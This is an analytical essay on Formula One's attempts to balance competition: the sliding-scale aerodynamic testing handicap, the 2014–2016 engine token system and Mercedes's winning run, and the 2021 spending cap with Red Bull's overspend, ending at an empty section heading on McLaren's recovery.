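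The handicap was small at first. In 2021 it ran from 90% of the baseline for the champion to 112.5% for tenth place, in steps of 2.5 points, according to The Race's *Mercedes bids to ‘completely offset’ aero testing handicap*. In 2022 the FIA doubled the steps and adopted the present range of 70% to 115%, which raised the last team's advantage over the champion from 25% to 64%. Motorsport Week's *Could the F1 grid be reshaped by the reset of aerodynamic testing* (2025) overstated this advantage by putting last-placed Alpine's wind-tunnel time at almost double that of McLaren, the leader. In computing, the champion now gets 4.2 million AUh and tenth place gets 6.9 million. The FIA applies the same percentages to the number of new shapes each team may simulate, so the champion gets fewer shapes but the same computing per shape.

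The FIA introduced the handicap alongside a large cut for every team. It reduced the baseline from 65 wind-tunnel runs a week to 40 for 2021, according to The Race's *F1's first attempt at performance balancing explained*. The 2022 scale then lowered the average allowance across the ten teams from 101.25% of the baseline to 92.5%.

| Period | Champion's tunnel runs per week | Tenth-placed team's tunnel runs per week |
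|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 (typical use) | Over 250 | Over 250 |
| 2014 | 80 | 80 |
| 2020 | 65 | 65 |
| 2021 | 36 | 45 |
| Since 2022 | 28 | 46 |

Even the last-placed team now has 29% fewer wind-tunnel runs than each team had in 2020, and the champion has 57% fewer. The handicap gives a weak team more testing than its rivals, but less than it had before. If a weak team improves faster than before, this is probably because it uses its runs better or because something else has changed, such as its budget.

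The FIA bases the scale on position alone, so a team that wins the title by one point loses as much testing as one that wins by 400. George Russell, then driving for Mercedes, suggested basing it on points instead, according to Autosport's *Russell suggests F1 aero testing rule tweaks*. The scale might also tempt teams to finish lower to get more testing, but each higher place brings substantial prize money. Motor Sport's *Fight for F1 championship places or finish lower for extra aero testing* treated the extra allowance as merely a consolation for losing a close fight.

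### Whether the handicap changed results

A team designs much of its car in the year before it races, so its allowance in that year matters as well as its allowance during the season. Here are both for each champion since the handicap began:

| Season | Constructors' champion | Allowance, first half of previous year | Allowance, first half of title year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mercedes | No handicap | 90% |
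| 2022 | Red Bull | 92.5% | 75% |
| 2023 | Red Bull | 75% | 70%, before a penalty for overspending |
| 2024 | McLaren | 90% | 85% |
| 2025 | McLaren | 85% | 70% |

In three of the five seasons, the reigning champion won again with the smallest allowance in the field. Red Bull won 86% of the races in 2022 and 2023, and RacingNews365's *Has F1's sliding scale wind tunnel rule worked?* concluded that the reduced tunnel time had not hurt it. That conclusion goes a little too far, since Red Bull might have won by more with a full allowance, but a handicap of this size clearly did not stop a team with a very good car from winning.

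Mercedes's decline in 2022 is better evidence that the handicap had an effect. The FIA had forbidden aerodynamic work on the redesigned 2022 cars before January 2021, so every team developed its car under the new scale. Cooper calculated that Ferrari, sixth in 2020, had 120 more tunnel runs than Mercedes in the first half of 2021. In 2022 Ferrari finished second and Mercedes, after eight titles in a row, came third. Ferrari's move ahead of Mercedes fits the handicap, but Red Bull beat both with only 24 more runs than Mercedes in those six months. Ferrari had also been unusually poor in 2020 and might have recovered without the extra runs.

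Teams at the bottom have done better since 2021. Williams finished last in 2018, 2019 and 2020. In every season since, the previous year's last-placed team has moved up: Williams from tenth to eighth in 2021, Haas from tenth to eighth in 2022, Williams from tenth to seventh in 2023, Haas from tenth to seventh in 2024, and Sauber from tenth to ninth in 2025. The handicap may not explain these gains, because a team in last place cannot fall further and ordinary variation will often lift it. The same three teams filled the top three places in 2020 and in 2025, after five seasons of the handicap. The order was Mercedes, Red Bull, McLaren in 2020 and McLaren, Mercedes, Red Bull in 2025.

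The handicap's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The spending cap began in the same year and applied to every team, so no team had one rule without the other. RacingNews365 expected the spending cap to be the main reason the field closed up, and noted that cars tend to converge anyway when the technical rules stay the same for several years. It also doubted that extra tunnel time could help a team a couple of seconds a lap behind catch up.

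Senior team staff tend to say that how much they learn from each run matters more than how many runs they get. Otmar Szafnauer, then in charge of Aston Martin, told Cooper that the restrictions would reward teams whose tunnels gave repeatable results, because those teams wouldn't have to do experiments twice. James Allison, the technical director of Mercedes, hoped to get so much more from each run and simulation that the team might "completely offset" its smaller allowance.

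McLaren's rise seems to support them. The team started 2023 well off the pace and then moved rapidly up the order, which its team principal, Andrea Stella, credited to a reorganisation of the aerodynamic department. In RacingNews365's *McLaren praise 'game changer' F1 rule*, Stella said that "the real game changer is the quality of the ideas" a team takes to the tunnel. The headline applied the phrase to the testing rule, which Stella had welcomed more mildly. McLaren then had 95% of the baseline, or 304 runs per period, while the leader had 70% before penalties, or 224. The extra runs must have helped somewhat once McLaren had better ideas to test. But the amount of testing doesn't easily explain its 2025 title, which it won with the smallest allowance all season.

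Mercedes's new processors give a rough idea of how much of the handicap efficiency can offset. If they did 20% more CFD per unit of counted computing, the team's 90% allowance in 2021 was equivalent to 108% on its old machines, more than the unadjusted allowance of every team except the bottom two. The 70% allowance of 2022 was equivalent to only 84%. Rivals could buy similar chips, and better chips don't increase the number of wind-tunnel runs. Efficiency gains of this size could cancel the original handicap but not the present one, so a champion now has to choose much better experiments than its rivals to stay ahead.

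## Rationed engine development from 2014 and the years of Mercedes wins

Mercedes won every constructors' title from 2014 to 2021, the longest run in the championship's history. The run began when Formula One replaced its frozen V8s with hybrid power units, and for the first three seasons the FIA rationed how much of an engine manufacturers could change. Mercedes started with by far the best engine, so these years are a good test of whether rationing protects a leader.

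### Equal fuel, different power

The 2014 power unit combined a V6 engine with two electric motor-generators. The MGU-K recovers energy as the car brakes and helps drive the wheels. The MGU-H sits on the turbocharger's shaft and turns exhaust energy into electricity. To restrain power, the FIA replaced the V8s' rev limit with a fuel-flow limit of 100 kilograms an hour, as Honda's *Evolution of the V6 Power Unit* explains. Cars also had to finish a race on 100 kilograms of fuel, when they had been using about 160, according to *A racing revolution?*.

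Fuel flowing at the maximum rate releases 1,240 kilowatts of heat, according to Autosport. An engine's power at full flow is therefore

power = 1,240 kW × thermal efficiency

where thermal efficiency is the share of the heat that the engine turns into useful work. The V8s had reached 29%, which on the new fuel allowance would have produced only about 360 kilowatts, or 480 horsepower. Westerhoff, in *Formula 1 Engine from Mercedes with over 50 Percent Efficiency*, reports that Mercedes put its first hybrid engine at 44%, which gives about 546 kilowatts, or 730 horsepower. In 2017 Mercedes passed 50% on the test bench, which gives at least 620 kilowatts, or 830 horsepower. This fits the team's own figure of 109 horsepower gained since 2014 on the same amount of fuel, which *Mercedes F1 engine hits new benchmark on dyno* quotes. Each percentage point of efficiency was worth about 17 horsepower.

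The FIA limited the materials, the main dimensions and the number of turbochargers, but not what a maker could spend on finding those percentage points. It also left the energy recovered from the turbocharger unrestricted, to encourage makers to develop the technology. They evidently did, because RaceFans reports that Ferrari and others spent nine-figure sums on the MGU-H and later lobbied to keep it.

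In the FIA's *Formula One Power Unit Regulations 2014* (2014), its head of powertrain, Fabrice Lom, said that stopping development was the most efficient way to cut development costs and worked well with mature technology. He warned that with new technology, a maker whose first product was superior could dominate for as long as the freeze lasted. The FIA therefore chose to tighten the limits on development gradually over seven years.

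### The token system

The FIA divided the power unit into 42 functions and gave each a weight of one, two or three tokens according to its importance, for a total of 66. A change to the oil pressure pumps cost one token, as Parkes, in *The end of Formula 1's engine token system*, explains. A change to combustion, which covered the ports, piston crowns, valve timing, injector nozzles and spark plugs, cost three. Each maker had a yearly quota of tokens, and the FIA also planned to close more and more functions to any change at all. Pitpass' *In season engine development to be allowed* gives the original schedule, from which the last column follows:

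| Season | Weight of closed parts | Weight of open parts | Quota | Quota as share of whole engine | Quota as share of open parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 61 | 32 | 48% | 52% |
| 2016 | 15 | 51 | 25 | 38% | 49% |
| 2017 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 30% | 39% |
| 2018 | 23 | 43 | 15 | 23% | 35% |
| 2019 and 2020 | 63 | 3 | 3 | 5% | 100% |

By the end, makers could have changed only the exhaust pipes leading to the turbine and two sets of wiring and electrical parts.

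The quota for 2015 was generous by comparison. A maker could redesign its combustion (3 tokens), cylinder head (2), pistons (2), fuel injection (2), compressor (2), turbine (2), both motor-generators (4) and battery cells (2) for 19 of its 32 tokens. At first, the rules on timing restricted makers more than the quota did. In 2014 makers had to register their engines by 28 February and race them unchanged all season, except for reliability fixes. They could use their tokens only over the following winter.

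Tokens were also a poor way to limit spending. A maker used them for the functions it changed on its registered engine, however many designs it had tested and rejected. A rich maker could try twenty pistons and race the best one for the same two tokens that a poorer maker used on its only attempt. The FIA's *2017 F1 Technical Regulations* (2016) also allowed a maker to change neighbouring parts without using more tokens, if the FIA was satisfied that those changes brought no extra performance.

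### Mercedes's lead and the missing date

Mercedes's engine had as much as 70 horsepower more than Renault's and Ferrari's in 2014, according to *F1 frontline with Mark Hughes*. At full fuel flow, this is equivalent to converting about four percentage points more of the fuel's energy into power. The gap was well above Renault's deficit of 30 to 50 horsepower in the V8 years. Mercedes won 51 of the 59 races from 2014 to 2016, and its three customer teams all finished in the top six in 2014, according to Mercedes-AMG F1's *The Past Six New F1 Eras* (2026).

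Renault and Ferrari wanted to keep developing their engines during the season. In October 2014 the sport's Strategy Group voted in favour, presumably by 15 votes to 3, according to Adam Cooper F1's *F1 Strategy Group votes for engine ‘unfreeze’ despite Mercedes opposition* (2014). The FIA's president and the sport's commercial chief had six votes each, and Ferrari, McLaren and Red Bull also voted in favour. Mercedes, Williams and Lotus, which would all race with Mercedes engines in 2015, voted against. A change for 2015 also needed the unanimous approval of a larger body, the F1 Commission, so Mercedes could block it.

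Toto Wolff, the head of the Mercedes team, argued that Formula One should settle its rules early and avoid "kneejerk reactions", according to Autosport's *Mercedes suggests it will not support F1 engine unfreeze*. Mercedes also feared higher costs. The objections were reasonable, since all the makers had started under the same rules and Mercedes had built a better engine. But the veto also suited Mercedes. In 2010, Adrian Newey had accused the company of a similar move, blocking any retuning of the Renault V8.

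Ferrari's James Allison got round the veto by pointing out that the 2015 rules set no date by which makers had to register their engines. The FIA accepted that it therefore couldn't enforce a deadline, so makers could use their tokens throughout the season. Hughes suspected that the FIA was relieved.

The loophole helped Mercedes's rivals only a little. At the first race of 2015, Mercedes had 7 tokens left, Ferrari 10 and Renault 12, according to *Honda has 9 FIA tokens for 2015 upgrades* (2015). Mercedes had therefore used 25 over the winter, Ferrari 22 and Renault 20. Ferrari and Renault may have been saving tokens for later, but at that point they were short of improvements ready to race, so a larger quota would not have helped. Hughes wrote of credible stories that Mercedes had found another 60 horsepower for 2015.

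The manufacturers gave up the token system in stages. In October 2015 they agreed to keep the quota at 32 tokens for 2016 and to keep open the functions that were due to close. Early in 2016 they agreed to abolish tokens from 2017. Renault's Cyril Abiteboul said that all the manufacturers needed the engines to converge, because a championship decided by engine performance "is not good for anyone". According to the BBC's *F1 to end engine restrictions in bid to improve competition*, the manufacturers had proposed the token system themselves.

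Mercedes agreed this time partly because the negotiations covered more than tokens. The end of the system was a key concession in return for lower prices to customer teams, according to *F1 to scrap power unit token system from 2017*. Parkes adds that the makers accepted price limits to avoid a plan for an independent engine. According to *FIA confirms revised engine regulations for 2017*, the final agreement also committed the FIA to stable engine rules until 2020. Stable rules are valuable to the leader. Parkes warned that Mercedes might use its new freedom to extend its lead.

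The FIA took some precautions against that. From 2017 it set minimum weights and dimensions for certain parts, including the crankshaft, at the level of the best existing engine. Lom explained in the FIA's *Discovering 2017 engine rules* (2016) that these minimums gave weaker makers a target and stopped the best from making those parts lighter or smaller. Development was also limited, because a maker could introduce new parts only when a driver took a new engine or other major unit, and each driver had four engines for 2017 and three for 2018.

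### Honda's late start

Honda announced in 2013 that it would return in 2015 as McLaren's engine partner. It had been out of Formula One since 2008, and had to set up a new organisation, find suppliers and learn the hybrid technology. According to Honda's *RA615H*, this left less than a year for development.

The FIA at first ruled that Honda, as a new maker, had to register its engine before the season and then leave it unchanged, as the others had in 2014. Honda objected that its rivals could now develop their engines during the year. Charlie Whiting, a senior FIA official, then gave Honda the average of the other makers' unused tokens, rounded down, according to Pitpass' *Honda free to develop PU in 2015* (2015). The other makers had 7, 10 and 12 tokens left, an average of 9.67, so Honda received nine.

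The established makers thought this too generous, because they had designed their engines without a benchmark, whereas Honda had watched them race for a full season. The BBC's account of why the sport dropped tokens makes the opposite point, that a new entrant faced the same restrictions at the same time as makers that had already learned from racing. Honda must have learned something about layout and reliability from watching, but it could not see how Mercedes burned its fuel.

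The ration may also have encouraged Honda to take a bigger risk. Autosport's *Technical insight* reports that Honda chose new, unproven technology because it did not want to start with a basic engine that would be hard to improve later. McLaren wanted a very compact engine to narrow the rear of the car, and Honda placed the compressor, turbine and MGU-H in the V between the cylinders. This left no room to enlarge the compressor or turbine. When one part of the assembly failed, mechanics had to replace the whole unit. McLaren scored 27 points in 2015 and finished ninth.

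Parkes thought that Honda would have had far fewer problems if it had been free to develop its engine. Its results in 2017, the first year without tokens, count against this. Honda moved the compressor to the front of the engine and the turbine to the back, much as Mercedes had done since 2014, and adopted a new ignition system. McLaren's score fell from 76 points in 2016 to 30 in 2017, and its partnership with Honda ended. Being free to redesign the engine also allowed Honda to introduce new faults, which took time to fix.

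Honda made progress after it moved to Toro Rosso in 2018 and began supplying Red Bull as well in 2019. Late in 2018 it introduced what it calls rapid combustion, in which jets of flame from a small chamber around the spark plug make the mixture at the edges of the cylinder ignite as well. In June 2019 it fitted a more efficient compressor, developed with engineers from its aircraft-engine business. One race later, Max Verstappen won in Austria, which was Honda's first victory since its return. The original token schedule would have barred changes to the compressor by then.

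For 2021 Honda redesigned almost every component, according to Honda's *RA621H*. It had shelved this design, but after Honda decided to leave the sport, its engine chief, Asaki, persuaded the company's president to revive it (Honda, 2021). Verstappen won ten of the 22 races and the drivers' title, while Mercedes kept the constructors' title. Honda says it gained over 100 kilowatts (134 horsepower) between 2015 and 2021. The engine programme took seven seasons and three teams to catch up, with the backing of a very large company.

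### How close the engines came

The makers and the FIA had agreed on a way to measure convergence between the power units. Lap times also depend on the car, so FIA engineers used simulation to calculate what each power unit contributed on every lap of the first three races. They took each maker's best result from each race, averaged the three, and converted this index into lap time around the Barcelona circuit. The target was for three of the four makers to be within 0.3 seconds of one another.

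Mercedes, Ferrari and Renault met the target in April 2017, according to Motorsport Week's *FIA analysis suggests top three engines now covered by 0.3s* (2017). Honda, as a later entrant, was outside the agreement. Whiting said the purpose was to find out whether measures such as dropping the tokens had worked, but three races were too few to show that. A journalist had also pointed out to Lom a year earlier that the leading maker could run its engine below full power for those races, which would make the gap in the index look smaller and give the Strategy Group less reason to intervene.

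Some of the convergence had happened earlier, while tokens were still in use. In July 2016 Ferrari's team principal, Maurizio Arrivabene, said his engine was as good as the Mercedes, and Christian Horner of Red Bull put Renault 47 horsepower behind, according to *Renault only 47hp behind now says Horner* (2016). Lom and Whiting both expected engines to converge naturally under stable rules. But by 2016 the token limits were much looser than originally planned, so this is weak evidence about what a strict ration would have done.

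Ferrari then moved ahead. After the Belgian Grand Prix of August 2018, Wolff said that Ferrari had the more powerful engine, as *Ferrari have the power advantage now* reports. A year later Motor Sport, using satellite-positioning data the FIA gives the teams, put Renault and Honda within 10 to 15 horsepower of Mercedes. Ferrari's advantage over Mercedes in qualifying was about 20 horsepower at most circuits and 30 at Spa and Monza. Mercedes, Renault and Honda, three of the four makers, were therefore within about 2% of one another, close to the spread between the V8s before their freeze.

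Rivals suspected that Ferrari was getting around the fuel-flow limit. An engine at 50% efficiency that burned 4% more fuel than the rules allowed would gain about 33 horsepower, the same as it would gain from a two-percentage-point rise in efficiency. The FIA issued technical directives, added a second fuel-flow sensor and investigated. In March 2020 it said it was "not fully satisfied" that Ferrari's engine had always been legal but could not prove a breach, and it reached a confidential settlement with the team. Ferrari maintained that the engine had always complied. Seven rival teams objected to the secrecy, according to *FIA “not fully satisfied” that Ferrari power unit was legal*.

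Hughes estimates in *How the fastest F1 cars ever got quicker in 2020* that Ferrari lost about 65 horsepower because of the directives. In Austria its cars went from the fastest through the speed trap to the slowest, according to The Race's *How Ferrari's 2020 design has caused a perfect storm*. GPblog's *Ferrari acknowledges the loss of engine power* (2020) reports that Mattia Binotto, Ferrari's team principal, admitted the directives had reduced the team's performance but said other makers had also had to adapt. The three teams that were slower in 2020 than in 2019 all used Ferrari engines.

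Mercedes gained about 25 horsepower over the same winter. It said that Ferrari's speed had forced it to work harder, according to GPblog's *AMuS* (2020), which also passes on estimates from the German magazine Auto Motor und Sport. An earlier report, GPblog's *German media*, gives the magazine's figure for Honda in late 2018. The estimates below show horsepower relative to Mercedes:

| Date | Estimate by | Ferrari | Renault | Honda |
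|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hughes | Up to −70 | Up to −70 | – |
| July 2016 | Arrivabene (Ferrari), Horner (Renault) | Level | −47 | – |
| Late 2018 | Auto Motor und Sport | – | – | −50 |
| September 2019 | Motor Sport | +20 to +30 | −10 to −15 | −10 to −15 |
| July 2020 | Auto Motor und Sport | −50 | −25 | −30 |
| 2020 season | Hughes | −65 | – | – |

The engines came closer in performance between 2014 and 2019, but the gap reopened in a single winter. The 2020 rules then kept it open. Because of the pandemic, the FIA banned engine upgrades during the season and limited test bench time, so Honda raced the same specification all year, according to Honda's *RA620H*.

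### Why Mercedes kept winning

Mercedes won less often after the token system ended, but it still won most races. Pitpass' *Manufacturers insist engine convergence is possible* (2019) reports that Mercedes engines won 89 of the 121 hybrid-era races up to the end of 2019, or 73.6%. The works team took all of those wins, including 51 under the token system, which leaves 38 for the next three seasons.

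| Seasons | Engine development | Races won by the Mercedes team | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Tokens | 51 of 59 | 86% |
| 2017–2019 | No tokens | 38 of 62 | 61% |
| 2020 | No upgrades during the season | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| 2021 | No tokens, first year of the cost cap | 9 of 22 | 41% |

We would expect this pattern if rationing had protected the leader, but other things also changed. The FIA made the cars wider for 2017 and altered their floors for 2021, and manufacturers were getting diminishing returns from engine development.

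Rationing cannot explain how Mercedes got its lead, because manufacturers designed their first engines before any of these limits applied. It does explain why nobody could reduce the lead during 2014. Its effect after that is less clear. In 2015 and 2016 Ferrari and Renault had 32 tokens a year and could use them during the season, and Ferrari at least seems to have caught up on power. The token system ended before tokens became scarce. The planned quota of three for 2019, with nearly all of the engine closed to changes, would have left Honda with whatever deficit it had at the end of 2018, perhaps 50 horsepower.

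Hughes faulted the original plan for applying a freeze to a new kind of engine, because makers' first attempts at a new design vary far more than their later ones. The figures support him. The V8s were within 1 to 2% of one another when the FIA froze them. In 2014 the gap between the new engines was about 9% of the 760 horsepower the FIA had expected from them.

Mercedes' better first engine explains its early titles well, but not all eight. Mercedes won the constructors' championship in 2018 and 2019, when Ferrari probably had more power. Every year, it also beat the teams it supplied with engines. Williams, Force India and McLaren did not win a race with Mercedes engines between 2014 and 2016, though they may not always have had the latest specification, because the FIA did not require makers to supply it until 2016.

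Racing Point provides a more direct test. In 2019 it already used Mercedes engines and had the seventh-fastest car. For 2020 it copied the design of the previous year's Mercedes, gained an average of 1.3 seconds a lap and had the third-fastest car. By Hughes's figures, 65 horsepower was worth about 1.3 seconds a lap, so the 25 horsepower that Mercedes added that winter would account for only half a second. Most of the rest presumably came from the copied chassis and aerodynamics. The 2020 Mercedes was still well ahead of the Racing Point.

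Money is harder to separate from skill. Mercedes could pay for the staff and test equipment to develop its engine and car together, and money probably explains why small teams could not compete for the title. But Ferrari was rich too, and Renault and Honda belonged to large carmakers, so money alone does not explain why Mercedes beat them. Honda's record suggests that spending helped mainly by letting a maker continue after its mistakes. Honda could afford to replace a bad design in 2017 and almost the whole engine again in 2021, whereas a smaller company might have given up after the first three seasons with McLaren.

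## The spending cap from 2021 to 2025

For most of Mercedes's run of titles, the FIA limited engine changes and wind-tunnel time but not spending. It had tried to cap spending in 2009 and failed. The cap that began in 2021 is the sport's most direct test of whether rich teams stay in front once they can no longer outspend the others.

### The cap that failed

In March 2009 Max Mosley, the FIA's president, offered teams a choice for 2010 between unlimited spending under the existing technical rules and a cap of £30 million a year (about $42 million at the time) with more technical freedom. The cap covered all spending, including the full commercial value of anything a team got free, according to Autosport's *The full decision by the FIA's WMSC*. Autosport's *Q & A with Max Mosley* says the plan would make it easier for new teams to enter and let existing ones race on much smaller budgets.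 Pocketmags' *Revolt over F1 budget cap* puts Toyota's 2008 budget at $446 million, more than ten times the proposed cap.

At the end of April the FIA raised the cap to £40 million and excluded drivers' pay, marketing and, for the first year, engines. F1Technical's *Decisions of the WMSC* (2009) says teams that accepted the cap would be allowed movable wings, engines without a rev limit, and unlimited track testing outside the season. New teams would also receive $10 million a year and free freight from the sport's commercial side. The Independent reported that Mosley hoped to add three new teams to the existing ten.

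The established teams objected to a championship with two sets of rules. Ferrari went to court to stop the plan and lost, and then FOTA, the teams' association, threatened to start a rival series. Mosley dropped the cap and agreed to leave at the end of his term. According to Rencken's *How Mosley's legacy is still ruling F1*, he refused to sign the Concorde Agreement, the contract between the teams, the FIA and the sport's commercial owner, until the teams promised to control costs another way. The teams came up with a Resource Restriction Agreement, and he signed the Concorde Agreement that August. According to Motor Sport's *Concorde deal is finally signed*, the plan was to return to the spending of the early 1990s, which the FIA unofficially put at about £50 million a year.

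The new agreement limited staff numbers and outside contracts rather than total budgets, and let teams trade staff against contracts. Martin Whitmarsh, who ran McLaren, told Rencken that the teams had looked for things that were easy to measure, because with accounts "people can be very, very creative". The teams soon loosened their planned limits. Auto123 reported that they had planned to cut spending on outside services from €40 million to €20 million in 2011 but settled on €30 million, and raised a planned staff limit from 280 people to 315. Teams policed themselves. A team that overspent had its next year's allowance cut by the same amount, and any team could leave the agreement without a penalty.

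In 2011 Rencken still thought the agreement had cut costs, but by 2020 he was calling it "toothless" in RaceFans. Ferrari and Red Bull left FOTA later in 2011 in a dispute over the agreement (Sky Sports, *Duo withdraw from FOTA*). The FIA tried again in January 2014, when the teams agreed unanimously to prepare cost-control rules for 2015 (FIA, *World Motor Sport Council 2014*, 2014), but no spending cap followed until 2021.

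The FIA had meanwhile chosen four new teams for 2010. RaceFans writes that they learned from the media that the cap was gone, after they had hired staff and signed contracts. One of them, USF1, had given the FIA the idea of racing on $40 million a year, but it never got a car as far as testing. The other three did race:

| Team in 2010 | Later names | Last season | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
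| Hispania (entered as Campos) | HRT | 2012 | 0 |
| Lotus | Caterham | 2014 | 0 |
| Virgin | Marussia, Manor | 2016 | 3 |

At the first race of 2010, the quicker Virgin was about four seconds slower than a Williams with the same Cosworth engine, and the Hispanias were about eight seconds slower. RaceFans estimates that the three teams spent a billion dollars between them, and that each needed about twice the promised $40 million a year to survive.

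Money was not their only problem. They had about nine months to prepare, whereas Haas, which entered in 2016 and is still racing, had two years. Virgin's first car could not carry enough fuel to finish a race at full speed and needed a new chassis. The new teams' failure shows how badly new teams can do when richer rivals stay uncapped, as these rivals did after stopping the £40 million cap. But because the new teams had these other problems, their failure doesn't show that the cap would have worked.

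### What the cap covers

The FIA and the teams agreed on a cap of $175 million for 2021, then lowered it when the pandemic left some teams short of money. Szabo's *The evolution of Formula One's Cost Cap* lists the resulting caps as $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022, and $135 million from 2023 to 2025. Press estimates had put the total budgets of the three biggest teams above $400 million each in 2019, but those totals included drivers' pay and other costs outside the cap. The cut for the leaders was therefore smaller than the gap between those totals and the cap, but still large. Small teams were already spending less than the cap.

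The $135 million is only a base. Under the FIA's *Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2024),

cap = ($135 million + $1.8 million × (races − 21)) × price index

where the index compounds average inflation in the G7 countries. With 24 races, as in 2024 and 2025, the cap comes to $140.4 million before inflation. If prices had risen by 10% since the base year, it would be about $154 million. Teams may also deduct $300,000 from their costs for each weekend with a sprint, an extra short race in which drivers can damage their cars.

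Besides drivers, marketing and the three best-paid other staff, the cap excludes rent, tax, travel to races, and the legal, finance and personnel departments. It also excludes what a team pays for its engines, up to a maximum that the FIA sets, and up to $10 million in staff bonuses for results, or $12 million if the team wins the title or finishes higher than in any of the previous three years. Engine makers have had their own cap since 2023.

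The exclusion for the three best-paid staff probably matters most to competition. A rich team can still offer a star designer any salary without having less to spend on new parts, but the salaries of the few hundred engineers who work under that designer count toward the cap.

Enforcement is much stricter than under the teams' own agreement. Each team sends audited accounts to the FIA, which can inspect the team's premises and computers. A rival with evidence of a breach can file a complaint, and the FIA can grant immunity to an employee who reports one. A team that exceeds the cap by less than 5% may get a fine or a sporting penalty, such as a cut in its aerodynamic testing. A team that exceeds it by 5% or more must lose constructors' points, and the FIA's judges can also exclude it from the championship.

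Teams still look for gaps in the rules. Otmar Szafnauer, then in charge of Alpine, said the rules were "so complex that inevitably, there are loopholes", according to Autosport's *Allison* (2023). The cap does not count work outside Formula One, so a team with a sister engineering business could learn something there and use it on its racing car. The FIA can now count up to two earlier years of such costs if the work no longer qualifies as separate.

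### What earlier spending still buys

A cap on yearly spending lets teams keep using the equipment they already own. The FIA's rules exclude depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads a machine's price over its life, so only the upkeep of a driving simulator bought in 2018 counts toward the cap. The FIA also exempted equipment still under construction at the end of 2020, provided the team's board had approved it before 31 October 2019 and it was in use by the end of 2022.

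Buying new equipment is harder. A second limit covers capital spending over four years, and anything above it counts towards the main cap. At first the FIA set the same limit for everyone, which pleased the teams that already had good equipment. Autosport's *How F1's new era has exposed the downside* quotes James Vowles, who had just moved from Mercedes to run Williams in 2023, as saying that Williams had no software to keep track of its parts. Other teams had used such systems for almost 15 years. A car has about 15,000 pieces. Vowles asked for an exemption so that Williams could catch up, and by 2024 the FIA had set different limits for different teams:

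| Teams | Four-year limit, 2024 | Four-year limit, 2025 to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Red Bull, Mercedes, Ferrari | $51 million | $42 million |
| McLaren, Alpine, Aston Martin | $58 million | $49 million |
| AlphaTauri, Sauber, Haas, Williams | $65 million | $56 million |

The weakest group can spend $14 million more than the strongest over four years, or $3.5 million a year. If both spent up to their limits and no equipment wore out or became outdated, a team in the weakest group that started with $60 million less equipment than one in the strongest would need about 17 years to catch up. It will not have that long, because the FIA plans a single limit of $36 million for all teams from 2029. Equipment does wear out, which closes the gap faster. The FIA also allows up to $55 million for wind tunnels on top of these limits.

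Knowledge also lasts, and teams do not have to value it in their accounts. A team that spent heavily before 2021 kept the methods it had developed and the staff who knew how to use them, unless those staff left or the team could no longer afford them under the cap. The FIA limited one kind of head start by banning aerodynamic work on the 2022 cars before January 2021, which stopped rich teams from doing that work while their spending was still uncapped.

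Good buildings and machines must help, but the teams that won under the cap were not the ones with the newest. Red Bull did its aerodynamic work in an old government wind tunnel at Bedford during its most successful seasons, and McLaren rented Toyota's tunnel in Cologne until 2023. Aston Martin could build a large new factory because the limits on capital spending exclude land and buildings. It moved into the factory in 2023, but finished fifth that year and seventh in 2025.

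### Red Bull's overspend and its two dominant seasons

The FIA's first review of the accounts found that Red Bull had broken the cap. The team had reported costs of £114.3 million for 2021, but the FIA found that it had wrongly left out or adjusted £5.6 million across thirteen items, including catering, apprenticeship levies, travel and stocks of parts. The correction brought its costs to £119.9 million, which was £1.864 million, or 1.6%, over the cap of £118.0 million. According to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022), the overspend would have been only £432,652, or 0.37%, if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly. *F1 cost cap* (Asher, 2025) gives the overspend as 5%, but that figure is the threshold for a serious breach.

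The FIA found no sign of bad faith and settled with Red Bull in October 2022. Red Bull paid a $7 million fine, which did not count towards its cap, and lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing for a year. The settlement meant it could not lose championship points. Max Verstappen had won the 2021 drivers' title for Red Bull on the last lap of the last race, so even a little extra spending could have decided it, but nobody can show that it did. Asher lists no other team that had gone over the cap by the end of 2024.

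The testing penalty looked more serious than the fine. As the new champion, Red Bull already had the smallest testing allowance, and the penalty cut it from 70% of the baseline to 63%, while Ferrari had 75% and Mercedes 80%, according to Autosport's *FIA hands Red Bull $7m fine, aero testing reduction*. Red Bull could therefore do about 202 wind-tunnel runs per period, compared with 240 for Ferrari and 256 for Mercedes. Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* predicted a severe effect.

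Red Bull won 17 of the 22 races in 2022. In 2023 it had the most dominant season in the championship's history, winning 21 of 22 races and losing only in Singapore, to Ferrari. It scored 860 points that year, compared with 409 for second-placed Mercedes.

The penalty probably came too late to affect the 2023 car much, since that car built on the 2022 one and was well advanced by October 2022. Any damage would have appeared later, and Red Bull did decline in 2024, winning seven of the first ten races but only two of the last fourteen. That timing fits a delayed effect from the testing cut, but McLaren was improving quickly by then, and Adrian Newey, Red Bull's chief designer, had announced that he was leaving.

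### Why rivals could not respond

Red Bull's rivals knew early in 2023 that they had the wrong cars. Before the cap, a rich team in that position would have built a new one. Nikolas Tombazis of the FIA, a former team engineer, recalls teams that started a season badly, redesigned almost the whole car in three or four months, and were winning races before the end of the year. In *F1's cost cap makes fightbacks more "painful", says FIA* (2023), he says the cap prevents any team from spending three times as much as another, but also limits upgrades, so recovery "can be quite long and painful".

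The cap therefore stops a rich leader from spending more to extend its lead, but it also stops a rich team that is behind from spending more to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on who has the best car when the cap begins to matter. If the leader is the richest team, the cap helps its rivals. In 2022 and 2023 the cap protected the leader, Red Bull, because the teams most able to threaten it were Mercedes and Ferrari, which in the past would have had the money to rebuild their cars.

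Aston Martin's performance director, Tom McCullough, told Autosport that the team could not afford every wing it wanted for every track, so it could not respond quickly to Red Bull's speed on the straights. The team had also thought in 2022 of many of the improvements on its 2023 car, but had to save them for the following season because it could not pay to make new parts. Autosport concluded that the cap changes the timing of a team's recovery but does not prevent it.

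The same delay makes a discovery worth more, because rivals take longer to copy it. Some people in the sport argued that with spending capped, the FIA could safely relax its technical rules and let engineers try more radical cars. Tombazis worried that a team might then gain an advantage through a research project and keep it for a very long time, because the restrictions would leave others no way to catch up. The FIA kept the technical rules tight partly for this reason.

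### McLaren's recovery

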